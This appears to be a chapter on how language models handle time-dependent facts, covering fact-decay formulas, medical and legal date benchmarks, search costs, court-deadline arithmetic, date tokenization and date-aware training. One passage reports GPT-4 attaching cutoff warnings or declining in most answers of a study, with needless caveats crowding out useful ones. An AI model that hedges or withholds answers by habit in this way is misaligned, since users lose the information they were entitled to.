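Suppose people hold an office for 48 months on average. Twelve months after the model's latest information, the person it would name is still in office with probability exp(−12/48), or about 0.78.

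A model that doesn't know the current date can average over the possibilities. If the elapsed time is equally likely to be 2, 12 or 22 months, the chances that the fact is still true are 96%, 78% and 63%, which average 79%. That is close to the 12-month estimate, so uncertainty about the date makes little difference here. Confidence in the wrong date causes a larger error, since a model that assumes 2 months have passed when 22 have would estimate 96% instead of 63%.

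*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. It estimated each rate from how often the post had changed hands before the model's cutoff. Methods were scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen changed fact as more likely to have changed than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gets 0.5. The formula got 0.709 on facts with earlier recorded changes. It got 0.5 on the other 8%, because it estimates a rate of zero for every post with no recorded changes and so can't distinguish between them.

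The models' confidence was almost no help in identifying outdated answers. Methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, because the models often gave outdated answers as confidently as current ones. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable signal for when to search.

A simple classifier that read the models' internal states did better than the formula, scoring 0.80 to 0.93. When the researchers could check only 20% of answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones and the formula found 49%. Training data can't contain changes that happened after it ends, so the classifier presumably detects something that predicts change, such as how often the holder of a post changes. It needs access to the model's internals, and the six models tested had at most 9 billion parameters.

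### Where a constant rate goes wrong

An average life can hide large differences between facts. Suppose half the facts in a group have a mean life of 12 months and the other half have a mean life of 84 months. The group's mean is 48 months, but only 62% of the facts still hold after a year, compared with 78% if every fact had a mean life of 48 months. Most of the survivors are long-lived facts, so 72% of all survivors will last through the following year. The group's rate of change falls with age even though each fact's rate is constant.

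Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, found this pattern using a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t / τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the time scale, and κ = 1 gives the constant rate. When κ is below 1, facts become less likely to change as they get older. This was true of every group of facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and of nine out of ten groups from 1,163 simulated patient records. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, becoming more likely to be replaced the longer a patient had been on them. The medical results may partly reflect the simulator's rules. In the same work, applying one rate to all facts performed 18 times worse than ignoring their age.

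If the rate is not constant, the model also has to consider how old the fact was at its last update. A fact that has lasted *a* months has a chance of S(*a* + *t*) / S(*a*) of surviving another *t* months. With a constant rate, this equals S(*t*), so the fact's age makes no difference. Zhang and Choi left out the start date for simplicity, which caused some of their errors. Their predictor estimated that the answer to "When did the last volcano erupt in Iceland?" would last ten years, so a three-year gap looked safe. But the stored answer, 2010, was eight years old in 2018, and another volcano erupted in March 2021.

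Some facts stop changing, like the number of episodes in a series that has ended. Others change on known dates, and for these, checking the schedule is more useful than estimating from a survival curve.

### Medical guidelines as a test

Treatment guidelines usually last for years, but following an old one can harm a patient. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (May 2026) introduced TempoMed-Bench, which tests whether models can tell successive versions of a guideline apart. They collected more than 20,000 candidate articles from a public medical archive, linked guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, and used language models to find recommendations that had changed. The resulting 721 multiple-choice questions each offer the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong ones and "I do not know".

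One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she is not obese, because her index is below 25. The 2024 guideline also considers excess fat and its effects on health, so the expected answer is clinical obesity.

GPT-5 chose the up-to-date recommendation 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05% of the time, and another wrong one 2.87% of the time. The remaining replies were invalid or "I do not know". When GPT-5 picked a wrong treatment or diagnosis, then, an earlier guideline had usually supported it. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs, which fits the earlier evidence that models know recent material less well.

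When the question named the year of the older guideline, the models were only 25.37% to 53.89% as accurate as they were on current guidance. The researchers also asked about the same recommendations for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.64% of cases. Knowing the latest guideline is therefore not enough to judge whether a doctor followed the rules in force a few years ago.

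Two sets of biomedical search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, gave mixed results:

| Model and tools | Correct on newer guidance | Correct on older guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.35% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.56% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.73% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |

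Without tools, GPT-5 scored higher here than in the main test, which included versions with rearranged answer options, so only scores within the table are comparable. Retrieval helped most with older guidance, but even the best combination got nearly half of those questions wrong. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that the researchers think conflicted with it.

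TempoMed-Bench does not test whether a model knows today's date, because its questions always name a guideline and a year. Language models wrote the questions and checked the differences they are based on, so the answer key may contain errors.

### What a lookup gains and costs

Searching helps much more with simple facts. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026 and gave the current date in every prompt. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. With search, Luna and six open-weight set-ups were right in 85.8% to 95.4% of the answers they gave.

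Some answers were outdated even after a search. On 8 August 2026, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Across the seven set-ups, replies based only on search snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for replies that cited a page the model had opened. Weaker models also opened fewer pages, which may explain part of the difference. But reading the page does matter, because when the researchers put the right page in the prompt, the number of outdated sports claims that Gemma 4 31B endorsed fell from 14 out of 50 to none.

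Harder questions leave more room for conflict between sources. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. The leading models' remaining errors came mostly from misleading pages they had retrieved alongside the right evidence. A model can't just choose the newest page, because that page can also mislead, for example by giving a US record when the question is about the world record.

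A model also has to recognise when it should search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran a search for at least 90% of questions about recent news and only 1% of general-knowledge questions. They did worse when the news question had no time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". "Who runs PayPal?" is an example of a question with no time cue whose answer can change.

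Searching for everything is wasteful. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that giving nine models a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but doubled the computation per correct response. It also made the models less likely to withhold an answer when a question had no definite one, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

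### Choosing a response

A model has four reasonable responses to a time-dependent question. It can answer plainly, answer with an "as of" date, look the fact up, or ask which date the user means. Asking makes sense when the question date is unclear. The choice among the other three depends on the probability p that the stored answer still holds and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

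Suppose an outdated answer carries a penalty of 100 points. Adding an "as of" date carries a penalty of 2 points, for the reader's attention it takes up, and halves the harm if the answer is old. Searching carries a penalty of 5 points and still gives an outdated answer 3% of the time, which is within the range Walters and colleagues found. These penalties are made up for illustration.

| Response | Expected cost |
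|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 100 × (1 − p) |
| Answer with an "as of" date | 2 + 50 × (1 − p) |
| Look it up | 5 + 3 = 8 |

The plain answer is best while p is above 0.96, the dated answer is best between 0.96 and 0.88, and searching is best below 0.88. For a fact with a mean life of 48 months, p reaches those limits about two and six months after the model's latest information. With Zhang and Choi's 50% threshold, the model would wait 33 months, which makes sense only if searching is expensive or unreliable.

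Needless warnings also make useful ones less effective, because readers who see the same caveat on every answer learn to skip it. Zhang and Choi gave an early version of GPT-4 a cutoff of September 2021 and a current date of 12 May 2023, and counted it as declining to answer 86% of their questions. That count includes any reply that mentioned the cutoff or a lack of real-time information, even if it contained an answer, so it measures how often GPT-4 gave a warning. In one of their examples, ChatGPT used four sentences where "Joe Biden, as of September 2021" would have been enough.

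Anthropic's instruction to say when an answer may be outdated avoids this problem if the model applies it only to facts that could plausibly have changed. The short form is also more informative than a general warning because it gives the reader the date to check from.

### Four examples

If countries change their capitals once every 200 years on average, a stored answer is still right after a year with probability 0.995. The expected loss is 0.5 units for answering plainly and 2.25 for adding a date, so a model can answer "Paris" without a caveat. It should add a date if it knows of a planned move or a recent change of name. Kazakhstan, for example, renamed its capital in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022.

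For an officeholder with a mean term of 48 months, when the model's information is 12 months old, the penalty is 22 units for a plain answer, 13 for a dated one and 8 for a search. The model should search and open a page that gives the current holder. Without a search tool, it should name the most recent holder in its training data and give the date of that information. If the elapsed time could be 2, 12 or 22 months, the model can use the average probability that the holder has not changed, which is 0.79, and the decision is the same. The average is sufficient because the penalties rise in direct proportion to the chance of a change.

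An outdated answer about a **drug guideline** might carry a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100. If the guideline also has a mean life of 48 months, a plain answer is best for only about six days after the model's latest information. A dated answer is best for about three months, and a search after that. The model should name the organisation and year of the version it used, so that a doctor can check it. To judge whether a patient's treatment followed the guideline, the model needs the treatment date and should ask for it if the conversation does not include it. For the Korean patient, the answer is different for treatment in 2022 and in 2024.

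A share price can change within seconds during trading, so the price a model learned in training is almost certainly out of date. The model should look up the price and give the time of the quote. If it has no tool for this, it should say that it can't provide the current price. An old price with its date may still help someone who only wants a rough figure.

A user who asks "What was the price at the end of last year?" may mean the calendar year or the company's financial year. If both prices are easy to find, the model can give both with their dates to save the user a follow-up message. If the user wants a full tax calculation based on one of them, the model should first ask which one to use.

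## Facts that change on an official schedule

The validity interval of a scheduled fact ends on a date that a rule sets in advance, such as the day a term of office expires or a law takes effect. When a fact can change at any time, a model can only estimate the chance that its answer still holds.

To use that end date, a model needs the rule as well as the current date. If d is the date of the change, then

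d = rule(starting event, calendar)

and the correct answer at time t is the old one if t < d and the new one if t ≥ d. A model that has the right date but not the rule can't tell whether the change has happened.

### An election, a law and a court deadline

The US held midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Suppose someone asks on 6 December who represents a certain district in the House of Representatives, and the sitting member lost. News reports from November name the winner, but under the Twentieth Amendment to the US Constitution, the old term runs until noon on 3 January 2027. The correct answer on 6 December is still the member who lost. In the notation used earlier, the record for this question has one entry that ends on 3 January and another that starts then:

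A(q) = { (outgoing member, 3 January 2025, 3 January 2027), (winner, 3 January 2027, 3 January 2029) }

This answer is premature, while most of the wrong answers described so far were out of date. A search tool can make the mistake more likely, because the newest pages are about the winner. Special elections, which fill the rest of an unfinished term, are an exception because their winners can take their seats as soon as the state certifies the result and the chamber swears them in.

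A law can have several start dates. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a law on the largest AI developers, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and its requirement for annual independent audits starts in 2028. "Is it law?" could therefore mean at least three things:

| Question | 6 December 2026 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the governor signed it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
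| Is it in force? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the audit requirement apply? | No | No | Yes |

A student writing about AI legislation probably wants the date in the first row, and a company's compliance officer wants the other two. The model can cover both by giving all three dates in one sentence, which is safer than a plain "yes".

The third example requires counting days under Rule 6(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs how US federal courts compute deadlines in civil cases. According to CustomsMobile's *Rule 6. Computing and Extending Time; Time for Motion Papers*, the count leaves out the day of the event that starts the period and includes every day after it, even weekends and holidays. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, the period runs to the next day that is none of these. The U.S. Court of International Trade's rule of the same title has the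 same steps.

Suppose a 21-day period starts on Friday 4 December 2026:

1. Leave out 4 December, so that Saturday 5 December is day 1.
2. Count every day. Day 21 is Friday 25 December.
3. Christmas Day is a legal holiday, so move on. The next two days are a Saturday and a Sunday.
4. The deadline is Monday 28 December.

A model that only adds 21 days to 4 December will get 25 December, which is three days early. The deadline also depends on which holidays apply. Under the same rule with England's bank holidays, it would be Tuesday 29 December, because Boxing Day falls on a Saturday in 2026 and the following Monday is the substitute holiday.

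The rule also changed in 2009. Until then, courts left weekends and holidays out of any period shorter than 11 days. A ten-day period starting on 4 December 2026 ends on Monday 14 December under the current rule, but would have ended on Friday 18 December under the old one. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas quotes a judge's complaint that "ten days always lasts at least fourteen days". A model's training data probably includes both versions, and even an official site may have an outdated one. For example, the text in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* is an old version.

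### Years and holidays that move

Governments, tax offices and schools start their years at different times, and they do not name them in the same way. These years were all in progress on 6 December 2026:

| Type of year | Name | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| US federal budget | Fiscal year 2027 | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 |
| Japanese government budget | Fiscal year 2026 | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 |
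| Australian income tax | 2026–27 | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027 |
| UK personal income tax | 2026–27 | 6 April 2026 to 5 April 2027 |
| US personal income tax | 2026 | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |

The US government names its fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, while Japan's government uses the year in which it starts. In early December 2026, fiscal 2026 was therefore over in the US but had almost four months left in Japan. Academic years also vary: English schools were in the first term of 2026–27, while Australian schools were finishing 2026. If a user asks about "this year's" budget or tax allowance, the model needs the country and the type of year to work out which dates the phrase covers.

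Some holidays follow the moon, so their dates can be calculated in advance. Chinese New Year, for example, falls on 6 February 2027. But the Chinese government announces each year which days people will have off around it, and some weekend days become working days in exchange. A model can therefore give the right date for the festival and still be wrong about whether an office is open.

The Islamic calendar adds uncertainty because in many countries a month starts only when the authorities accept a sighting of the new moon. Eid al-Fitr, for example, should fall on about 9 or 10 March 2027 by calculation. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a question-answering system that converts Islamic dates with fixed rules, using Saudi Arabia's official Umm al-Qura calendar. Its replies include a warning that the local date may differ by a day, which is appropriate because calculation cannot settle the date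 in advance.

### What a model can project past its cutoff

Suppose Claude Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, receives these questions on 6 December without a search tool. It can work out that the midterms have taken place, since federal law sets the date, and that the old House is still sitting, but not who won. Its training data may mention the Illinois bill, but the model can't infer that the governor signed it in July. The court deadline is the easiest of the three because the model needs only the rule, the starting date and a list of holidays, all of which were available before its cutoff.

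A scheduled change also limits how long a model should rely on an old answer. Under the constant-rate formula, an officeholder with a mean term of 48 months has about a 0.07% chance of leaving on any particular day. For a House seat, much of the chance falls on one day every two years. On 2 January 2027, a model can name the member listed in its training data with fair confidence. From the afternoon of 3 January, unless it can look up the election result, it should add that the term has ended and that its training data does not show who won.

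Some schedules set only a latest possible date. A British prime minister can call a general election early, so the five-year limit on a parliament sets only the latest date for the next election. If enough years have passed, a model can conclude that an election has taken place, but it can't rule one out before the limit is reached.

Legislators and courts also change schedules after publishing them. In August 2025, Colorado moved the start of its AI law from February to June 2026, so a model trained before then would have given the old date. According to Crushendo's *FRCP 6 Computing and extending time*, Juneteenth was added to the legal holidays listed in Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure on 1 December 2023. D.C. Courts made a similar change in 2024 and also added Emancipation Day, a local holiday.

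Some changes come too late to appear in any published calendar. Under Rule 6, a day that the President declares a holiday counts as a legal holiday, so a declaration for 28 December would move the deadline in the example to the 29th. Justia's copy of the rule also allows more time if the clerk's office is inaccessible on the last day, for example in a snowstorm. A model's projected date is therefore based on the rules available to it, and someone should check those rules again as a distant deadline approaches.

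### LexKairos: laws, cases and time limits

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested how well models handle dates in Chinese law. Their benchmark, from August 2026, has 3,800 questions in three dimensions:

- **Statutory temporal knowledge.** The model recalls when a law took effect, which version was in force on a given date, and whether a named version was in force then. One question asks which version of China's Arbitration Law was valid on 2 March 1998.
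- **Case temporal modelling.** The model reads a court case, puts events in order, counts the days between them and finds the events in a given period.
- **Statute-case temporal reasoning.** The model applies a legal time limit to the facts of a case, for example to decide whether the plaintiff sued too late.

The researchers ran eight models. They compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning, either in a built-in thinking mode or, for Llama and DISC-LawLLM, in response to an instruction to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons first. The overall score is the average over nine kinds of question, and the last three columns average the scores within each dimension when the model reasoned first:

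| Model | Overall, direct | Overall, reasoning first | Statutes | Cases | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 93.4 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 93.8 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.1 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 89.1 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8 | 72.7 | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| LegalOne-8B | 35.3 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.5 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 81.6 | 63.3 |
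| DISC-LawLLM-7B | 41.1 | 38.2 | 24.3 | 43.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 31.6 | 18.3 | 38.2 | 38.1 |

With reasoning, the stronger models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and both DeepSeek models) counted the days between two events correctly at least 98% of the time. The questions were multiple choice, though, so a rough estimate could sometimes be enough to pick the right answer.

Naming the version of a law in force on a given date was much harder, and no model got more than 60.6% right. On average, 85.2% of the errors named the right law but gave the wrong version label. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because a law's name without a label counts as the original version, so a model that leaves out "2009 Amendment" gets no credit. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, 59.5% of its label errors were omitted labels. LegalOne-8B more often invented a label for a law that should have had none.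 Having both models reason before answering changed the mix of errors but did not solve the problem.

When the question named the version of a law and asked only whether it was in force, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 got 92.9% right. Half of that could come from guessing, but a model also has less to recall when it only has to check a version. An application could therefore list the versions of a law with their dates and let the model choose.

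Reasoning first did not always help with time limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.2 and 83.0 on the two kinds of time-limit question when it answered directly, and 74.4 and 73.8 when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-9B ran out of room before answering in almost 23% of cases. When the researchers instead gave it legal instructions written for the task, its output was up to 70% shorter and its scores were about as good. The test had only 289 time-limit questions, so small differences between models mean little.

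The low scores on versions and time limits suggest that models lack or misapply the right rule more often than they miscount the days. LexKairos questions supply the relevant dates, so models do not have to work out today's date.

### How well models do date arithmetic

The 2024 benchmark *Test of Time* separates date arithmetic from questions about how events relate in time. It shares only its title with the 2025 study of scientific papers mentioned earlier. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) ran the benchmark on several small and mid-sized models in November 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.9% and GPT-5 nano scored 32.0%. These scores partly measure formatting, because the official scoring program marks any reply it can't read as wrong.

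The same researchers wrote a benchmark of calendar problems, including business days, week numbers and clock changes. GPT-5 nano did best of the seven models, scoring 73.2% on 500 realistic problems. The older open models scored between 10% and 28%, excluding one that failed to produce usable answers. Week numbers can surprise people too. The international standard puts 1 January 2021 in week 53 of 2020, and 1 January 2027 in week 53 of 2026.

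The business-day problems exclude weekends but count public holidays as business days, so they are easier than the Christmas deadline. After training on 60,011 computer-generated problems, four open models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new problems from the same generator. The three models with usable results on the realistic set scored only 36.6% to 45.2% there, so they had evidently learned the style of the generated problems better than how the calendar works.

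Date arithmetic may not be a separate skill. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that improvement on one task labelled as arithmetic carried over to others with the same label. Knowledge, by which they mean remembering how time typically works, best explained performance. This could be why a model that adds 21 days correctly can still miss a rule about holidays, though the study did not test legal deadlines.

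### What happens when a tokenizer splits a date

Before a model can use a date, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and it often cuts dates in awkward places. One tokenizer turns "20250312", for 12 March 2025, into "202", "503" and "12". The middle piece contains the last digit of the year and the whole month.

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measured this damage with a date fragmentation ratio:

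F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × lost + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ

Here "split" is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a year, month or day, and "lost" is 1 if the separators disappear. N is the number of tokens, N₀ is the number in an ideal division, and θ measures how much the tokenizer's division differs from the ideal one. A perfect division scores 0. Over a range of dates, the OLMo tokenizer averaged 0.15 and the Qwen tokenizer averaged 0.55.

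The researchers then gave models 6,500 questions with dates in various formats. Every model was right at least 88% of the time when asked whether two differently written dates were the same. Date arithmetic was harder. OLMo 2 7B scored 64.7%, GPT-4o mini 56.7% and Llama 3.1 8B 34.5%. On questions about a passage of text, GPT-4o mini scored 71.2% with dates like 12/03/2025 and 61.2% with the same dates written without slashes, like 12032025.

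Accuracy tended to be lower where fragmentation was higher, with a correlation of −0.61 across periods and −0.42 across formats. Bhatia and colleagues link heavy fragmentation to drops of up to 10 points on unusual dates, such as those in past centuries or the future. But training data also contains much less about those periods, which could lower accuracy regardless of how the tokenizer splits the date. The models differed in size too, and larger ones recovered the meaning of a split date in earlier layers.

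A follow-up suggests that the effect depends heavily on language. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. For date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic but only −0.17 in English. In English, accuracy was more closely related to how neatly the model's internal states ordered the years.

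These are correlations, and only two languages, Hausa and Arabic, were counted as having little training text. GPT-4o also did better in Arabic (71.3%) than in English (54.3%), which scarce data alone doesn't explain. For English prompts, splitting is probably a minor problem with current models. Still, writing "12 March 2025" instead of "20250312" takes almost no effort, and it also prevents confusion between day and month.

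### Converting between calendars

Converting a date to another calendar requires more than counting. The Islamic year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, and the Chinese and Hebrew calendars add a month in some years. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date a few days or weeks later in another.

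The models averaged 34.5% over reference dates from 1960 to 2060. They did worse on future dates than on past ones, and worse when converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. Even 34.5% may overstate their ability, because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes".

GPT-4o did far better when it wrote a short program that called a calendar converter, averaging 95.31%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 59.29% without the converter. Giving GPT-4o a search engine raised its accuracy on future dates by less than a percentage point. The converter also produced the reference answers, so the 95.31% measures how well the model used the tool and doesn't test whether the tool's dates were right.

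Tests from 2026 show that non-Gregorian calendars still cause difficulty, at least for small models. Some questions in the five-language study gave dates in the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar, and tokenizers generally broke these into more fragments than Gregorian dates. But the study tested arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, so it did not directly measure conversion between calendars.

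Japan's traditional calendar counts years from the start of an emperor's reign, so 2026 is Reiwa 8. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that leading models could do basic conversions, but most models did poorly on harder tasks and gave inconsistent answers. Neither people nor models can predict how long a reign will last, so a contract that runs until Reiwa 40 may end in a year with a different era name.

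### When a program should do the sum

A model can reasonably count a few days within one month by itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives the distance from 3 to 18 January as an easy case. It treats calculations that cross into another month or involve a leap year as harder, and finding the weekday of an arbitrary date as harder still. It provides three simple tools for adding days to a date, counting the days between two dates, and finding a date's weekday.

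The consequences of a mistake matter as much as the difficulty of the calculation. A 98% success rate at counting days is good enough for planning a holiday, but a law firm would get one deadline in fifty wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines. It proposes checking deadline calculations with formal proofs, using the example of German law, under which a deadline on a weekend or public holiday also moves to the next working day.

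In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) tested a system that used a language model to extract the dates from British employment claims and a program to apply the time-limit rule. The basic limit is three months "beginning with" an event such as a dismissal, so the day of the event counts, unlike under the US rule. For a dismissal on 4 December 2026, the last day to claim is 3 March 2027, before any extra time for conciliation talks.

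After people checked the extracted facts, the program matched six of seven tribunal rulings. GPT-5.4, answering directly, applied the "beginning with" rule correctly in all seven cases, but in two its verdict contradicted its own calculation. Across three GPT models, six of 21 replies had this contradiction. Each of the six classified a late claim as on time, which is more dangerous for a claimant than the opposite mistake.

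The researchers also created 427 variations by moving the starting dates. A small Gemma 4 model was right 90.2% of the time with the program and 61.2% without it on the 286 variations that both methods answered. But the combined system declined to answer a third of the variations. If those count as errors, it scored 60.4% and the model alone scored 64.6%. The variations come from only seven case records. The program also generated the reference answers, so the test would not reveal a mistake in the program's version of the law.

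Most errors occurred before the arithmetic, when the system could not tell which date in the document was the legal starting point or found several candidates. When it had the right starting date, it was correct 98.3% of the time. A calendar tool is therefore worth using for any deadline, but the model or a person still has to choose the event, the rule and the list of holidays.

A model can also reach the correct deadline from the wrong starting date. Under Rule 6(a), a 21-day period that starts on 4, 5, 6 or 7 December 2026 ends on 28 December. A reply about such a deadline should therefore give the starting event, its date and the rule along with the result, for example "Monday 28 December, 21 days from service on 4 December under Rule 6(a), moved past Christmas and the weekend." A lawyer who knows that service took place on 8 December can then see that the deadline is the 29th.

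## Training models to settle the date before they answer

Even when the prompt includes the date, a model still has to pick the answer that is correct for that date. If the prompt has no date, the model has to estimate one first. Training could improve both steps. Researchers have trained models on several parts of the problem, though apparently never on all of them together.

### Learning facts together with their dates

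In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues tested putting the year in front of each piece of pretraining text, so a sentence from a 2014 article began with "year: 2014". When some articles describe LeBron James as a Cavaliers player and others as a Lakers player, a model trained on them without dates may end up with little confidence in either team. Adding the years allows it to learn a different team for each period.

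The training task was to fill gaps in sentences. If x is the sentence, y the missing words and t the year, an ordinary model learns P(y | x) and the dated model learns P(y | x, t).

The researchers continued training Google's T5, which is now obsolete, on a million news articles per year from 2010 to 2018. For comparison, they trained one model on the same articles without the years, and nine models on one year each. They then tested all of them on TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-gap questions whose answers changed between 2010 and 2020. Niwa and colleagues also took their questions from this set, including the one about Ronaldo's club.

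The first two columns give F1 scores, where higher is better, and the last gives perplexity, where lower is better:

| Training | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | Perplexity on news from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles without years | 28.1 | 19.8 | 14.37 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 23.30 |
| Articles with years | 29.6 | 22.2 | 13.58 |

Adding the year brought modest gains, which were slightly larger in a version with 11 billion parameters and absent in the smallest one. The dated model did better on 2019–20 because it was better at carrying over the facts that had stayed the same. None of the models predicted the facts that changed after 2018.

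Adding the year also improved the model's calibration. The researchers took questions the models had answered correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward, up to 2029. The dated model lost confidence faster in facts that had changed during the 2010s than in facts that had not. In a second test, with 86 handwritten questions, it was less certain about where an annual sports event would take place than about where a landmark such as Seattle's Space Needle would be. From about 2022 it also became less certain about the landmarks, which it should not have done. Still, it had learned roughly how fast different facts expire without being given a survival formula.

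Training a model on text labeled with its date also reduces the training needed to update it later. When articles from 2019 became available, 10,000 more steps on an equal mix of old and new text brought such a model to the level of one retrained for 300,000 steps.

An article's publication date is only a rough guide to when its facts were true, because articles also discuss the past and the future. The model can answer for 2019 if the question comes with "year: 2019", but the method doesn't train it to do the hardest part, which is working out which year to put there. Some later pretraining tasks come closer to teaching this. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* mentions one called document timestamping, in which a model predicts the date of a text.

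### Moving a trained model to a chosen year

Zhao and colleagues tested whether they could change the year that Llama 2's answers reflect, which was 2019 before any adjustment. They used TAQA, their set of 20,148 questions whose answers change often. The average question has more than 15 different answers, and about 96% of the questions had a new answer after 2019. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and 92.5% of the 200 checked by hand were correct.

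They compared three methods. Only time-aware prompting, described earlier, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds the year and five dated examples to the question.

Target-year fine-tuning trains the model on the answers for one year without mentioning a date, so the model has to learn the year from the answers alone. Training a smaller Llama 2 on 5,000 questions that it already had some chance of getting right worked slightly better than training it on all the questions. This is further evidence that the training mostly brings out facts the model has already stored.

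Adaptive fine-tuning accounts for a model's knowledge ending at different times for different subjects. For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model for each year, working backwards from 2022 until one closely matched the correct answer for that year. They then trained the model to begin its reply with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year and the answer. For example, if the most recent year for which the model correctly names a company's head is 2020, it learns to state 2020 and give that year's answer.

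To compare the methods, the researchers needed a score that gives some credit for an answer that used to be right. Let Fⁱ(â) be the word overlap between the model's answer â and the correct answer for year i. The decayed F1 score for a target year j is

F_decay(â) = max over i of Fⁱ(â) × 0.8^|i − j|

where i runs from 2000 to 2023. Suppose the target is 2022 and the model names someone who left the job at the end of 2019. The answer matches 2019 perfectly, so it scores 0.8³, or 0.51. An answer last valid in 2012 scores 0.11. The formula uses the absolute difference, so an answer that only became right in 2023 also loses a fifth of its credit.

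These are the results for the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. The last column gives each answer full credit if it was right in any year from 2000 to 2023:

| Method | F1 for 2022 | Decayed F1 for 2022 | F1 for 2021 | Best match in any year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 | 34.1 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompting for 2022 | 27.4 | 40.3 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
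| Fine-tuning to 2021 | 20.8 | 39.3 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

The rise from 17.2 to 27.9 is the 62% improvement mentioned earlier. Prompting raises the score almost as much, by 59%, but it needs the examples as well as the year. The score was 24.4 with the year and five examples whose answers never change, and 27.6 with the dated examples and no year. Llama 2 could evidently infer the intended year from five answers that were right in 2022, so a model can work out an unstated date from facts in its context.

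Both methods that aim at 2022 slightly lowered the share of answers that were right in any year. A model steered towards a year that its training data barely covers will sometimes give a name that was never right instead of an outdated one. Adaptive fine-tuning avoids this but scores about two points lower on 2022. Its advantage on matches in any year is larger in the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.2 after adaptive fine-tuning and 46.5 after fine-tuning to 2022.

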